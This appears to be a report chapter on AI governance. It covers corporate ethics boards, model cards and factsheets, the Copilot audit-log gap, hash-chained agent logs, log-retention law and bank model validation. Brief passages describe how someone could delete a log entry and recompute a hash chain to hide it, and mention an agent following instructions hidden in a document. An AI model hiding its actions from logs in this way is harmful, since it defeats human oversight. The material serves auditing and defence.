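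In 2023 IBM signed a £54.7 million contract to develop a biometrics platform for the British Home Office. The work starts with fingerprints, but later stages add facial matching for immigration and then for law enforcement, according to Wilding's *IBM promised to back off facial recognition*. The platform compares one person's photograph with many in a database. In September 2020 IBM had described this kind of matching as the "most likely to be used for mass surveillance, racial profiling" and other abuses.

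IBM denied that the contract broke its commitment. It said that the platform identifies suspects from stored photographs and cannot take in video, which is normally needed to pick faces out of a crowd. The denial is defensible as a reading of the 2020 letter, because a system built for one customer is not a general-purpose product, but it is much harder to reconcile with what IBM wrote that September. The reply that Wilding quotes does not mention the ethics board, so it is unclear whether the board reviewed the contract or what conditions it set. An audit trail open to outsiders would show both.

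### Designing a review board

IBM's published descriptions differ on whether its ethics board gives advice or holds a veto. Montgomery and Rossi refer to a "decision-making process", while Reed describes the board as advising on policy but also mentions uses that need its approval. Christina Shim, a board member, told Technology Magazine (2025) about the "recommendations that we put forward". Most likely, the board decides some cases and advises on others, and the senior leaders above it can overrule it.

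Schuett, Reuel and Carlier point out in *How to design an AI ethics board* that an ethics board usually cannot force a company's directors to do anything, and that its advice will achieve less if the directors care mainly about profit or prestige. Other teams may also assess risks less carefully if they expect a stronger board to catch everything. Schuett and colleagues suggest telling those teams clearly what the board will and will not check.

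A board's membership affects what it knows and how freely it can speak. Employees understand the products but depend on the company for their careers. Outsiders are freer to object, but companies hesitate to give them a veto, according to IMD's *How organizations navigate AI ethics* (2023). SAP, a German business software company, uses both. Its external advisory board reviews high-risk uses and suggests improvements to the ethics policy, while an internal committee oversees everyday work and answers employees' questions. The outsiders probably still rely on the internal committee for information about the company's work.

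Google announced an external council in 2019 and shut it down a week later because of objections to some of its members. Ben Wagner, an AI researcher quoted in Times Republican's *Real or artificial?* (2019), drew the lesson that an ethics board also needs an institutional framework that makes the company accountable. Without one, he argued, such boards can be "ethics-washing", a show of ethics meant to avoid regulation.

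IBM's ethics board reports to senior leaders, so its objections go to people who presumably also answer for the company's revenue. Schuett and colleagues recommend that an ethics board have a direct channel to the board of directors, ideally to its risk committee. Employees could then also go to the ethics board when, for instance, a research lead threatens to fire an engineer for reporting a safety flaw. This would only work if employees trusted the ethics board, which is unlikely if it answers to the same managers.

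Conflicts with sales show how much power a board has. In September 2020 a financial firm asked Google's cloud business to help it use AI to decide whom to lend to. Google expected the market for such work to grow to billions of dollars a year. An internal committee of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers still voted unanimously against the deal, because a model trained on past lending might repeat past discrimination. The committee also ruled out all other deals on creditworthiness until research on bias had advanced.

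By contrast, Axon, which makes Taser weapons and police body cameras, announced plans in 2022 for drones with Tasers in schools without first consulting its external board. Nine of the eleven members resigned, which drew attention to the dispute but effectively ended the board.

An ethics board that can refuse deals is still part of the company whose deals it reviews. Jascha Galaski of the Civil Liberties Union for Europe told Reuters that transparent and independent company committees could be better than any other solution, but he did not think they were realistic and preferred external oversight. The companies replied that acting responsibly was in their financial interest and that they would welcome clear regulation if it was flexible.

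### What 17 practitioners said about review boards

Famous cases at large technology companies are a poor guide to how boards work elsewhere. Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024), in *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, approached 35 people who worked with AI or data science and interviewed 17 of them between July and September 2023. Eight worked in industry, and three each in government, universities and non-profits. The researchers chose people with technical or hands-on jobs because executives and marketing staff might know the official policy but have little experience of it.

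Eight of the 17 had a review board at their organisation: four in health, two in finance, one in technology and one in government. Five of these boards could stop a project. Both finance boards decided by consensus. One health board needed a majority, another needed unanimity, and a third left the decision to its co-chairs. The fourth health board and the technology and government boards had no power to decide.

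The amount of review also varied. The finance boards and some of the health boards examined every model, and the finance boards looked more closely at riskier ones. Others looked only at documents or waited for a developer to ask for a review. One interviewee in finance said that approval could be nearly instant for a low-risk model and take two weeks to a month for a complex one. In health, approval could take more than a year for a tool that worked with electronic patient records. Five boards relied on volunteers, and one interviewee said it was hard to get timely work from them because the board came second to their main jobs.

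Ten interviewees said that fitting governance into existing structures, such as a bank's risk management, helped it succeed, and six mentioned support from leaders. IBM similarly built on an existing structure by expanding its privacy programme. Thirteen interviewees mentioned tension between responsible practice and profit as a challenge, often because reviews slowed development. Six had trouble enforcing responsibility, especially where the board could not stop a project.

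Hadley and colleagues conclude that review boards are among the more effective approaches. They base this on practitioners' opinions and did not compare the harm done by AI at organisations with and without boards. Nearly everyone with a board struggled to define success. Some counted reviews or registered tools, but nobody gave a threshold for a good result, and a count of reviews would rise even if every review were useless. Two wanted to count the mistakes that reviewers caught, which would be better evidence.

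The sample was also small, and the researchers did not intend the results to be generalised. The technical staff they interviewed may not have known about reviews elsewhere in a large organisation. The study still shows that some boards can stop a project while others can only comment on its paperwork.

### Datasheets and model cards

An ethics board, whatever its powers, works mostly from documents that other people have written. Model documentation has three common forms. A datasheet describes a data set, a model card describes a model, and a factsheet describes a model or a whole AI service from the first request to daily use.

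Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for data sets in 2018, taking the idea from the electronics industry, where components come with a sheet listing their operating limits. A data set's creators answer questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled it, which uses suit it, how they will distribute it, and who will maintain it. They also record whether the people in the data knew about the collection and agreed to it.

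Suppose a water company wants to use hourly smart meter readings to find hidden leaks in its customers' pipes. The datasheet would record that the company fitted smart meters in houses first and has few readings from flats. A developer who reads this will expect a model trained on the data to work less well in flats, and can collect more readings before training it.

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in a 2019 paper. A card covers the model's purpose, intended uses, training and test data, results, ethical concerns and limits. Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to report results separately for different groups, and for combinations of groups such as older women. The card for the water company's model might look like this.

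| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and owner | LeakFinder 2.1, March 2026; network operations team |
| Purpose | Flags homes whose hourly water use suggests a hidden leak |
| Intended use | Staff check each flag, then offer the customer a free inspection |
| Uses to avoid | Charging customers for suspected leaks; restricting supply; working out when a home is empty; any use in shops or factories |
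| Training data | Readings from 40,000 homes, 2022 to 2024, mostly houses |
| Test data | 2,000 other homes that engineers inspected in 2025, of which 400 had leaks |
| Known limits | Regular water use at night can look like a leak; no tests in freezing weather |

The results follow in a second table. The first two rows leave out homes where people regularly use water at night.

| Homes in the test | Leaks caught | Homes without leaks wrongly flagged |
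|---|---|---|
| Houses (1,200) | 216 of 240 (90%) | 48 of 960 (5%) |
| Flats (600) | 84 of 120 (70%) | 24 of 480 (5%) |
| Homes with regular night use (200) | 34 of 40 (85%) | 48 of 160 (30%) |
| All homes (2,000) | 334 of 400 (83.5%) | 120 of 1,600 (7.5%) |

### What a reviewer can learn from the card

The upper rows show two problems, and a reviewer who saw only the bottom row might approve the model without noticing them. The model misses 30% of leaks in flats but only 10% in houses. It is also six times as likely to raise a false alarm about a home with regular night use as about other homes. People in homes with regular night use include night-shift workers and patients who run a dialysis machine while they sleep. The reviewer could ask the team to let customers register their night use and then test the model again.

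Readers can also use the card to work out how often a flag will be right. In the test, the model flagged 264 houses and 216 of them had leaks, which is 82%. But a fifth of the test homes had leaks, probably because engineers tend to inspect homes where they already suspect one. If only 2% of all homes leak, 20 of every 1,000 ordinary houses would have leaks, and the model would catch 18 of them. It would also wrongly flag 49 of the other 980, or 5%. Only 18 of the 67 flags, or 27%, would be right. For homes with regular night use, the same calculation gives 17 correct flags out of 311, or about one in 18.

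This makes the list of uses to avoid much more important. A free inspection that finds nothing wastes an hour, but charging a customer for a leak that does not exist would be unjust, and most flagged customers would have no leak. The 2% is not on the card, though, so the reviewer would have to get it from someone who knows the network.

Results for small groups also need caution. The model caught 34 of the 40 leaks in homes with night use, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 93%. A reviewer should not conclude that the model catches more leaks in these homes than in flats.

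The reviewer cannot tell from the card alone whether the figures are correct, and would need the test data or access to the model to check them. The team may never have calculated results for some groups, such as tenants who need a landlord's permission for an inspection. The card lists working out when a home is empty among the uses to avoid, but the reviewer would need access logs to know whether anyone is doing it. The reviewer also cannot tell whether staff check each flag, whether the model has become worse since March, or who accepted the residual risk. This card is unusually complete, since studies of published model cards have found that developers often leave parts of them empty.

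### IBM's factsheets

IBM researchers led by Matthew Arnold proposed factsheets in 2018, modelling them on the supplier's declaration of conformity, a document in which a manufacturer states that its product meets a standard. A factsheet can describe a whole AI service, which may contain several models. That is useful because models that each pass their own tests can still work badly together.

In later work, IBM researchers developed a method for collecting the facts from several people over the system's life. No single employee knows everything a reviewer needs, and a data scientist who fills in the whole document after the work is finished will have to guess at some of it. At the water company, the work could divide as follows:

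- The business owner records why the company wants the model, which uses it has ruled out and which risk tier applies.
- The data scientist records the training data, the method and the first test results.
- The validator, who did not build the model, records a separate set of tests.
- The operations engineer records when each version went live, and any faults or changes in performance since then.

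Suppose the data scientist recorded that the model caught 81% of leaks in flats, and the validator later found 70%. A model card would normally contain only the final figure. A factsheet contains both, so a reviewer can ask why they differ and perhaps discover that the first test used only newly built flats. The reviewer can also see whether anyone retested the model after a change. An engineer can get a version with the technical detail, while a customer service manager gets a page on when to distrust a flag.

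IBM's governance product can automatically fill in some of a model's factsheet, such as its version and test scores. This saves work and prevents copying errors, but somebody still has to write down the reasons for decisions, such as why the team accepted a 30% rate of false alarms.

In her Senate testimony, Montgomery compared factsheets to nutrition labels and urged Congress to require developers to disclose how they build their models and how well the models perform. The comparison is a little generous, because the law prescribes which nutrients a food company must list and in what units, so shoppers can compare two cereals, whereas an AI supplier largely chooses its own tests and the groups for which it reports results. Two water companies could each publish an honest, complete factsheet, one with results for houses and flats and the other for old and new pipes, and a buyer would still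 not know which model was better.

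## Microsoft 365 Copilot: missing entries in an audit log

Factsheets and model cards describe how a system behaves in general, but a company needs the system's logs to find out what it did on a particular day. Microsoft 365 customers rely on the Unified Audit Log, a central record of what users and administrators do across Microsoft's office services. An employer can search it to see, for example, which files a salesperson opened in the week before leaving for a competitor.

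Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that can find and summarise a company's files. When it reads a file for a user, the access should appear in the audit log. On 4 July 2025 Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security training company Pistachio, noticed that the access was sometimes missing from the log. He describes the case in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*. Korman found the fault by accident while testing a product that used the log, so other people could have triggered it without knowing. According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025), the gap was in the content of the log's entries about files in SharePoint Online, Microsoft's cloud file store.

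Korman reported the fault to Microsoft at once. Copilot's behaviour had changed by 10 July, and Microsoft later told him that the full fix would come on 17 August. Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, had already spoken about the problem at the Black Hat conference in August 2024, according to heise online's *AI assistant*. Customers' logs may therefore have been incomplete for at least a year.

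### Microsoft's investigation and what customers heard

Microsoft's 2026 transparency report describes a fault that matches Korman's, though it does not name him or give dates. A separate logging platform had captured the file accesses missing from the audit log. Microsoft analysed more than 90 million log records from that platform to see how far the problem had spread and which customers it might have affected. It found no evidence of harm to customers and no confirmed case of anyone exploiting the fault, which it then fixed. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, also mentions no direct harm, but it draws on news coverage and so adds little independent support.

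The second platform provides good evidence of which files Copilot read, but weaker evidence that nobody was harmed. Microsoft could see that Copilot had read a price list on a salesperson's behalf, but usually only the employer would know whether the salesperson had a good reason to want it. Microsoft also does not say what period the 90 million records cover, so it is unclear whether they go back to Bargury's talk.

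Korman's main complaint was about disclosure. On 14 August Microsoft told him that it had no plans to inform customers. It also declined to give the flaw a CVE number, which would have listed it in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities that security teams check. Microsoft first explained that customers did not need to do anything because the fix would reach them automatically. As heise online points out, Microsoft had promised in 2024 to issue CVE numbers for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers did not need to act. Microsoft then told Korman that it had rated this flaw "important", one level below "critical". Korman accepts that the refusal fitted Microsoft's policy for flaws with that rating but thinks the policy is wrong.

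His argument is stronger because customers had past investigations to reconsider, even though they had no software to update. A hospital might have searched the log in spring 2025, found no sign that an employee had looked at a patient's file, and closed the case. It would have needed to know that the log might have been missing entries. Microsoft described the fault in its transparency report about a year after the fix, but a hospital's security team is unlikely to look there for news about its own logs.

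### Decision trails and run-time trails

The Copilot fault affected the run-time trail, the part of an audit trail that records what a system did, including its inputs, the model version, the tools it called, its outputs and any human overrides. An audit trail also includes a decision trail, which records what people decided about the system, including who approved which version, on what evidence and under what conditions.

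An investigator often needs both. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a bank whose chatbot answers mortgage questions. A customer follows the chatbot's advice and later learns from the bank's underwriters that the recommended mortgage does not suit their income. From the run-time trail, the bank could find the customer's question, the answer, the model version and instructions in use, and what the chatbot had looked up in the product catalogue. The bank might discover that the chatbot had used an out-of-date eligibility rule.

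The bank would then want to know how that could happen. The decision trail would show who approved the model and its training data, which tests they saw, who opened the chatbot to more customers, and whether anyone had authorised an emergency change. The version number connects the two trails. Without it, the bank could have complete records of the conversation and the approvals but not know which approval covered the model that gave the advice.

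Ojewale and colleagues find that companies often have much of this information, but it is scattered across places such as experiment records, configuration files and email threads. They built an open-source software library that collects such events in one log, which shows that the recording is technically feasible.

The second example concerns a tool that drafts doctors' notes after a visit. Patients with abnormal test results get their follow-up appointments late, and the hospital wants to know whether the drafts left out the recommendation for follow-up. It would help to know how often doctors accepted a draft almost unchanged. A log of only the final notes could not show this, because a note that a doctor had checked carefully might be identical to one accepted unread.

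### What a chain of hashes can and cannot reveal

A useful log must be complete, meaning that it records every event it is supposed to. It should also be tamper-evident, so that nobody can alter or delete an entry without leaving a sign. Many products offer tamper evidence through hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from data and that changes if the data changes. In a hash chain, the program calculates each entry's hash from both the entry and the previous hash.

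In a toy version that can be checked by hand, a log lists the numbers of the files an AI system has read. Each fingerprint is calculated by multiplying the previous one by three, adding the file number and keeping the last two digits. The first entry has no previous fingerprint, so its calculation starts from zero.

| Entry | File read | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 3 × 0 + 27 = 27 | 27 |
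| 2 | 14 | 3 × 27 + 14 = 95 | 95 |
| 3 | 63 | 3 × 95 + 63 = 348 | 48 |
| 4 | 58 | 3 × 48 + 58 = 202 | 02 |

Suppose somebody deletes entry 2 to hide that the system read file 14. An auditor who recalculates the chain goes from entry 1 to entry 3 and gets 3 × 27 + 63 = 144, which gives a fingerprint of 44. The log has 48, so the auditor knows something has changed.

A more careful culprit would also recalculate the later fingerprints. The shortened chain would then run 27, 44, 90, and every step would be correct. The auditor could detect the deletion only by comparing the last fingerprint with a copy kept by someone else, such as an outside party who had recorded 02 at the end of the day. Real systems use much stronger hash functions, whose fingerprints are so long and unpredictable that nobody can in practice construct a false entry to match one. They still need the outside copy, because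 a culprit could recalculate their fingerprints too.

But suppose the system also read file 31, between entries 2 and 3, and the software never recorded it. The chain is still 27, 95, 48, 02, every calculation is correct, and the outside copy matches. Hashing can't reveal the missing event, because the fingerprints depend only on what reached the log. A hash chain would also protect an entry that lacks the name of the file, without revealing the omission. That seems to be closer to what happened with Copilot.

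*No Decision Without a Record* (2026) adds that a chain still passes its checks if the newest entries are lost, because the remaining links are intact. In the toy log, losing entry 4 leaves 27, 95 and 48. A crash could cause this accidentally, and crashes tend to happen when a system is under stress, which is also when an investigator is most likely to need the log.

One remedy is to prevent the system from acting until its record is safely stored. *No Decision Without a Record* reports that current drafts from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, contain this requirement. However, the system then stops working whenever the log does. That is reasonable for an agent that makes payments, but perhaps not for one that searches a staff handbook. The software must also check that each entry has the necessary details, or it will act after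 storing an incomplete record.

The other remedy is to compare the log with a record that the AI system does not write. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) says the comparison should run in both directions. If the mail server delivered an email that is missing from the agent's log, that points to a gap in the log. If the agent logged an email that the server never delivered, that may point to a false or failed entry. Microsoft's second platform made such a comparison possible for Copilot, but only Microsoft had access to that platform.

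Buyers should therefore be careful with products described as tamper-proof. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) presents a logging system for AI agents that guarantees only the integrity of the events that reach the recorder. The paper explicitly excludes completeness from the system's goals.

### An example log for an agent

Agents need more detailed logs than chatbots because agents act on other systems. Suppose a housing association gives its staff an agent that can read files and draft emails, but a person must approve each email before it is sent. M. Okafor, who manages repairs, asks it to send a list of jobs to a roofing contractor. Every entry below also has the same task number, so an investigator can collect them from the different systems.

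| Time | Written by | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | Agent | Request from M. Okafor: send Hale Roofing the June repairs list. Agent version 3.2; model version of 14 April; instructions version 18 |
| 09:14:05 | File server | Agent read "June repairs", version 6, for M. Okafor; file fingerprint 8c1f |
| 09:14:11 | Agent | Wrote draft 1 to Hale Roofing's office address; attached file 8c1f |
| 09:14:12 | Approval service | Showed draft 1 to M. Okafor and held it |
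| 09:14:50 | Approval service | M. Okafor changed the inspection date from 3 June to 4 June, which created draft 2 |
| 09:14:58 | Approval service | M. Okafor approved draft 2 with attachment 8c1f for this recipient |
| 09:14:59 | Mail server | Delivered draft 2 to Hale Roofing's office address; attachment fingerprint 8c1f |

The next day a tenant complains that the roofing contractor has her mobile number. The file had a column with the phone numbers of all 60 tenants in the building. The association can tell from the log which file the agent read, who asked for it, who approved the email and where it went. The matching fingerprints show that the attachment did not change between approval and delivery. The association can also see that Okafor corrected a date, so she probably read at least part of the message.

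It matters that different systems wrote these entries. Zhao gives an invented example in which a firm states that a person approves every external email. The agent's own log contains a confirmation from its chat window for an email to a press address, but the server that issues permissions has no record of an approval for that email. If the server's records are complete, the firm's claim fails. The confirmation in the agent's log is weak evidence because the agent's software is recording its own actions. In the housing association's log, a separate approval service recorded the approval and tied it to one recipient and one attachment, so the agent could not reuse it for another email.

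Zhao also warns that some proposed minimum standards would not require such details. An IETF draft on agent identity requires a log to include the requested action but does not require information that determines its effect, such as the recipient. A log could meet that minimum by recording that the agent sent an email, without showing to whom.

Several questions remain open even with the fuller log, including why the agent attached the whole file when it could have copied only the addresses and the repairs. An engineer could try to reproduce the behaviour from the agent's instructions and the file's fingerprint, which are both in the log, but the log does not contain a reason. Some models write out their reasoning before they act, and the association could keep that text as a useful clue, though it is not always an accurate account of what caused the action.

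The log also does not show whether Okafor opened the attachment. She had 46 seconds, which was long enough to glance at it, but the corrected date proves only that she looked at the message. The same doubt applies to approvals given through Copilot Cowork's prompts. The log alone does not establish whether sending the phone numbers broke the association's rules. An investigator also needs the version of the policy in force that day, which belongs in the decision trail.

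### Legal duties to keep logs

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it after release. For systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by their faces, the logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. Providers of other high-risk systems have to work out which events are relevant.

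Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires providers to keep automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. Both duties cover only logs under the company's control, and other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period. Deployers must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must stop using it and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities.

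These duties will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and most everyday uses of an office assistant such as Copilot would fall outside the high-risk class. But the duties would cover a company that used one to rank job applicants. That company would depend on its supplier for the logs and might have trouble proving that it had kept them. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, observes that most medium-sized companies have retention policies but often cannot show that these cover their AI systems or that anybody knows how to retrieve the logs.

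Microsoft keeps audit logs of other companies' AI applications for 180 days under its pay-as-you-go service. Six calendar months are always at least 181 days, so a deployer required to keep logs for six months would have to arrange slightly longer storage.

California already has a stricter rule for employment. Since 1 October 2025, employers there have had to keep automated-decision data for at least four years, according to the California Civil Rights Council's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025). They previously had to keep employment records for two years. The rule covers a system's inputs and outputs and any data used to customise it for a particular employer, according to the legal blog Data Protection Report (2025). It also covers tools that only assist a human decision, such as one that picks out applicants without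 a degree for a recruiter to look at.

Four years is long enough to help an applicant who suspects discrimination. Someone rejected in January might not learn until the autumn that others had the same experience, and a company that kept its logs for only six months would have deleted them by then. Employers also have a reason to keep their decision trails, because under California's rules evidence of bias testing counts in an employer's defence.

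Colorado will follow on 1 January 2027, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, companies that use automated systems to influence important decisions, such as those about loans, jobs or housing, must keep records for at least three years after each decision. They must keep the records reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance, such as version identifiers, change logs and documents on significant safeguards. California's rule is more explicit about the data behind each decision.

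### Full logs and privacy

A more detailed log can do more harm if the wrong person reads it. People ask an office assistant about their health, their pay and their difficulties with a manager. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365*, a guide from a company that sells log analysis software, argues that putting the details of such exchanges in a general audit log would seriously violate users' privacy. Doing so would also give an attacker who took over one administrator's account a large collection of company secrets.

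Under retention rules, a Californian employer that screens 20,000 applicants a year will hold data on about 80,000 people after four years, most of whom it never hired. European data protection law, by contrast, requires companies to keep personal data no longer than they need it. The AI Act allows that law to change its six-month minimum for keeping logs, but it contains no guidance on how a company should weigh a possible future investigation against the privacy of everyone in the log.

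Companies can reduce the conflict by keeping the record of events separate from their content. The housing association's log contains the file's name and fingerprint but none of the 60 phone numbers. Security staff can use it to trace the email without seeing any tenant's details, and the association can keep the file under tighter access controls. *Agent Flight Recorder* similarly encrypts the content of every event by default, and the operator can then show an auditor a single event without revealing the rest.

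Access control also has to cover changes to the log. The agent and the managers whose approvals the log records should be able to add entries but not edit or delete them. Reading the content should also create an entry, since administrators might browse colleagues' questions out of curiosity.

Separation has limits, however. If an attacker hides instructions in a document and an agent follows them, an investigator needs the document's text, and a fingerprint can only confirm whether a surviving copy is the right one. A company could keep the full content for a few weeks, when most investigations begin, and the rest of the log for years. That would shorten the time private material is at risk, but if a fault lasted as long as Copilot's, which may have gone unfixed for a year, the company would have deleted most of the content from that period by the time anyone fixed it. Employers in California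 must keep hiring data for longer than a few weeks.

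## Large banks: independent validation of models

Large US banks kept inventories of their models and had separate teams check them long before technology companies set up AI offices. Banks use models to decide whom to lend to, to value their investments and to work out how much money to hold against losses. A bad model can cost a bank enough to make it fail, so supervisors took an interest early. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on credit-scoring models in 1997 and on model validation in 2000. Microsoft's first Responsible AI Standard came in 2019.

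Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks relied on models that underestimated how many investments would lose value at the same time, according to *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker. The article blames part of the losses on a lack of independent challenge. The OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which the Federal Reserve issued jointly as letter SR 11-7, extended earlier advice on validation to cover how banks develop, use and govern models. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the third federal bank supervisor, adopted it in 2017. Regulators in other countries wrote similar guidance, according to *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) by CRA, a consultancy that sells help with such programmes.

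On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with a shorter text, SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the main ideas but gives banks more freedom in applying them.

### Effective challenge

Both texts rely on effective challenge, which is critical analysis by experts who can get a model changed. Under the 2011 guidance, it depends on incentives, competence and influence. Challengers have a stronger incentive to find faults when they are separate from the developers and when the bank's pay practices support them. They need technical skill to find the faults, and authority and senior managers' backing so that others don't ignore their criticism. The 2026 text similarly lists expertise, sufficient independence and organisational standing.

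A model's users cannot replace independent reviewers. They know the business and may notice odd results, but the OCC warned in 2011 that they are less likely to question results that benefit them. For example, a manager whose bonus depends on lending volume has little reason to report that the bank's model approves too many applicants.

### Which models get the closest review

Under SR 26-2, a bank decides how closely to review a model based on the model's inherent risk and materiality. Inherent risk comes from the model itself, such as its complexity, its assumptions, the quality of its inputs and any gaps in the data. Materiality depends on how the bank uses the model and combines exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to the bank's decisions, which the bank can measure, for instance, by the size of the loan portfolio. Purpose is the kind of task the model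 is used for, and the agencies generally consider a model riskier if it helps the bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks.

Suppose a bank uses a neural network to forecast how many customers will visit each branch, and a formula with eight inputs to decide on car loans in a $6 billion portfolio. The neural network has more inherent risk, but a bad forecast would only lengthen queues. The formula is far more material and should get the closer review. If the bank judges the branch model immaterial, it may do little more than list it, monitor its performance and check whether anyone has started using it for something important. The guidance gives no method for weighing inherent risk against materiality, so two banks could reasonably rank the same models differently.

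The agencies also want banks to consider risk across models. If the car loan formula and the model used to estimate losses rely on the same unemployment forecast, one bad forecast could lead the bank to lend too much and set aside too little for losses.

### The three parts of validation

Validation consists of assessing conceptual soundness, analysing outcomes and ongoing monitoring. To assess conceptual soundness, validators examine the model's design, assumptions and data, and the tests the developers ran. When the theory behind a model is hard to inspect directly, validators may compare the model with others that do the same job, or use interpretability measures, which estimate how much each input affects the result.

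In outcomes analysis, validators compare the model's output with what actually happened. For example, they can test a model that predicts defaults by running it on old loans and comparing its predictions with the number of borrowers who defaulted. Ongoing monitoring continues these checks after release because the bank's products, its customers and the economy change.

Validation generally comes before a model's first use. The guidance allows exceptions for reasons such as an urgent business need, if the bank tells the people concerned about the model's limitations and considers controls such as closer monitoring. It sets no deadline for finishing a late validation. CRA recommends that banks make such exceptions rarely and set their own deadline.

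### A car loan model, from approval to restriction

The car loan formula estimates the chance that a borrower will default within a year. Developers built it in 2023 from loans made between 2019 and 2021, and held back some of the 2021 loans for testing. It predicted 200 defaults among the held-back loans, and 204 occurred. This is a good result, but the test loans came from the same period as the loans used to build the formula, so the validator tests it on loans made in 2022. The bank repeats the comparison every January, once another year's results are complete. Each row below covers a sample of 10,000 loans.

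| Loans made in | Check | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults | Actual divided by predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Developers' test | 200 | 204 | 1.02 |
| 2022 | Validation, January 2024 | 210 | 231 | 1.10 |
| 2023 | Monitoring, January 2025 | 215 | 249 | 1.16 |
| 2024 | Monitoring, January 2026 | 220 | 286 | 1.30 |

Some error is normal. Even if the model were exactly right about the 2022 loans, the number of defaults would miss the prediction by 14 or more about a third of the time. The 21 extra defaults in that sample are therefore weak evidence of a fault. Chance would almost never produce the 66 extra defaults among the 2024 loans. (Both statements assume that borrowers default independently of one another. They do not in a recession, when many people lose their jobs at once, and banks' models before 2008 underestimated connections of this kind.)

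The validator approved the model in February 2024 on the condition that the bank would act if the ratio in the last column went above 1.20. The validation report also warned that the bank should not use the model widely for loans of more than six years without further analysis, because only 5% of the loans behind it ran that long. Nobody did this analysis, but the lending department then began to promote longer loans, which have lower monthly payments, and by 2024 they made up 30% of new car loans.

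In January 2026 the validator separates the two kinds of loan. Among the 7,000 shorter loans, the model predicted 140 defaults and 147 occurred, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among the 3,000 longer loans, it predicted 80 defaults and 139 occurred, 74% more than predicted. If the bank loses $12,000 on each default, the 59 extra defaults cost it $708,000 in this sample.

The validator restricts the model rather than withdrawing it, because it still works for shorter loans. A loan officer must now review every application for a longer loan, and the bank must multiply the model's default estimates for these loans by 1.75 until the developers deliver a new version. The head of car lending objects because longer loans bring in much of the department's new business. If the head of car lending can overrule the validator, the bank will have documented the fault without correcting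 it.

The bank could also have acted earlier. Defaults within a year take a year to count, but the growing share of longer loans was visible in the applications within months. SR 26-2 includes changes in products and clients in what banks should monitor, and a report on the mix of applications would have shown the bank this change before most of the losses occurred.

### What the bank writes down

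SR 26-2 does not prescribe any forms. An effective inventory has enough information for the bank to understand the risk of each model and of all its models together. Documentation should help the bank track recommendations, responses and exceptions, and keep a model running when staff leave. For the car loan model, a careful bank might keep these records.

| Record | Written by | Contents |
|---|---|---|
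| Inventory entry | Model owner | Purpose, owner, size of the portfolio, why the model is material |
| Model documentation | Developers | Data from 2019 to 2021, the eight inputs, assumptions, rejected alternatives, test results |
| Validation report, January 2024 | Validator | Results for the 2022 loans; warning about loans over six years |
| Approval, February 2024 | Validator | Permitted uses; duty to act if the ratio exceeds 1.20 |
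| Monitoring reports, every January | Model owner | Predicted and actual defaults, changes in products and customers |
| Restriction, February 2026 | Validator | Evidence, new limits, deadline for a new version, the lending head's objection and the reply |

As in other companies, internal audit checks the programme itself and generally does not repeat the validator's calculations. An auditor who read this file would ask why the lending department was able to expand longer loans despite a written warning, and whether the same had happened with other models. The auditor would probably also ask who read the January 2025 report, in which the ratio had already risen to 1.16.

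### Models from outside suppliers

The agencies apply the same principles to a model that a bank buys, even if the bank can't see its code, data or method. Sound practice includes understanding the supplier's design, development data and test results, monitoring how well the model works, and documenting and evaluating any changes the bank makes to it.

If the bank had bought its car loan model, it could still have compared predicted with actual defaults, because this requires only the predictions and the bank's own loan records. But it might not have learned that the supplier had built the model using so few long loans, and its validator would then have had no reason to write the warning.

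CRA considers the expectations about suppliers stricter than before and hard for small banks to meet, because small banks have little bargaining power over a large supplier. It suggests pooled reviews and shared standards could help. Larger banks can build their own models for comparison. CRA writes that banks "must" understand a supplier's model, but the guidance describes this as sound practice and does not require it.

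### What changed in April 2026

The agencies expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It may also be relevant to a smaller bank that has many complex models or goes beyond traditional community banking. In 2025, the OCC had already told community banks that the old guidance did not require them to validate their models every year.

Examiners will no longer criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but they can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. SR 11-7 was also called guidance, but according to the American Banker article, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that it was legally a rule. The change may weaken validators inside banks. In the car loan dispute, the head of lending could now argue that no examiner will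 object if the bank departs from the guidance, though this would be true only until examiners judged the lending itself unsafe.

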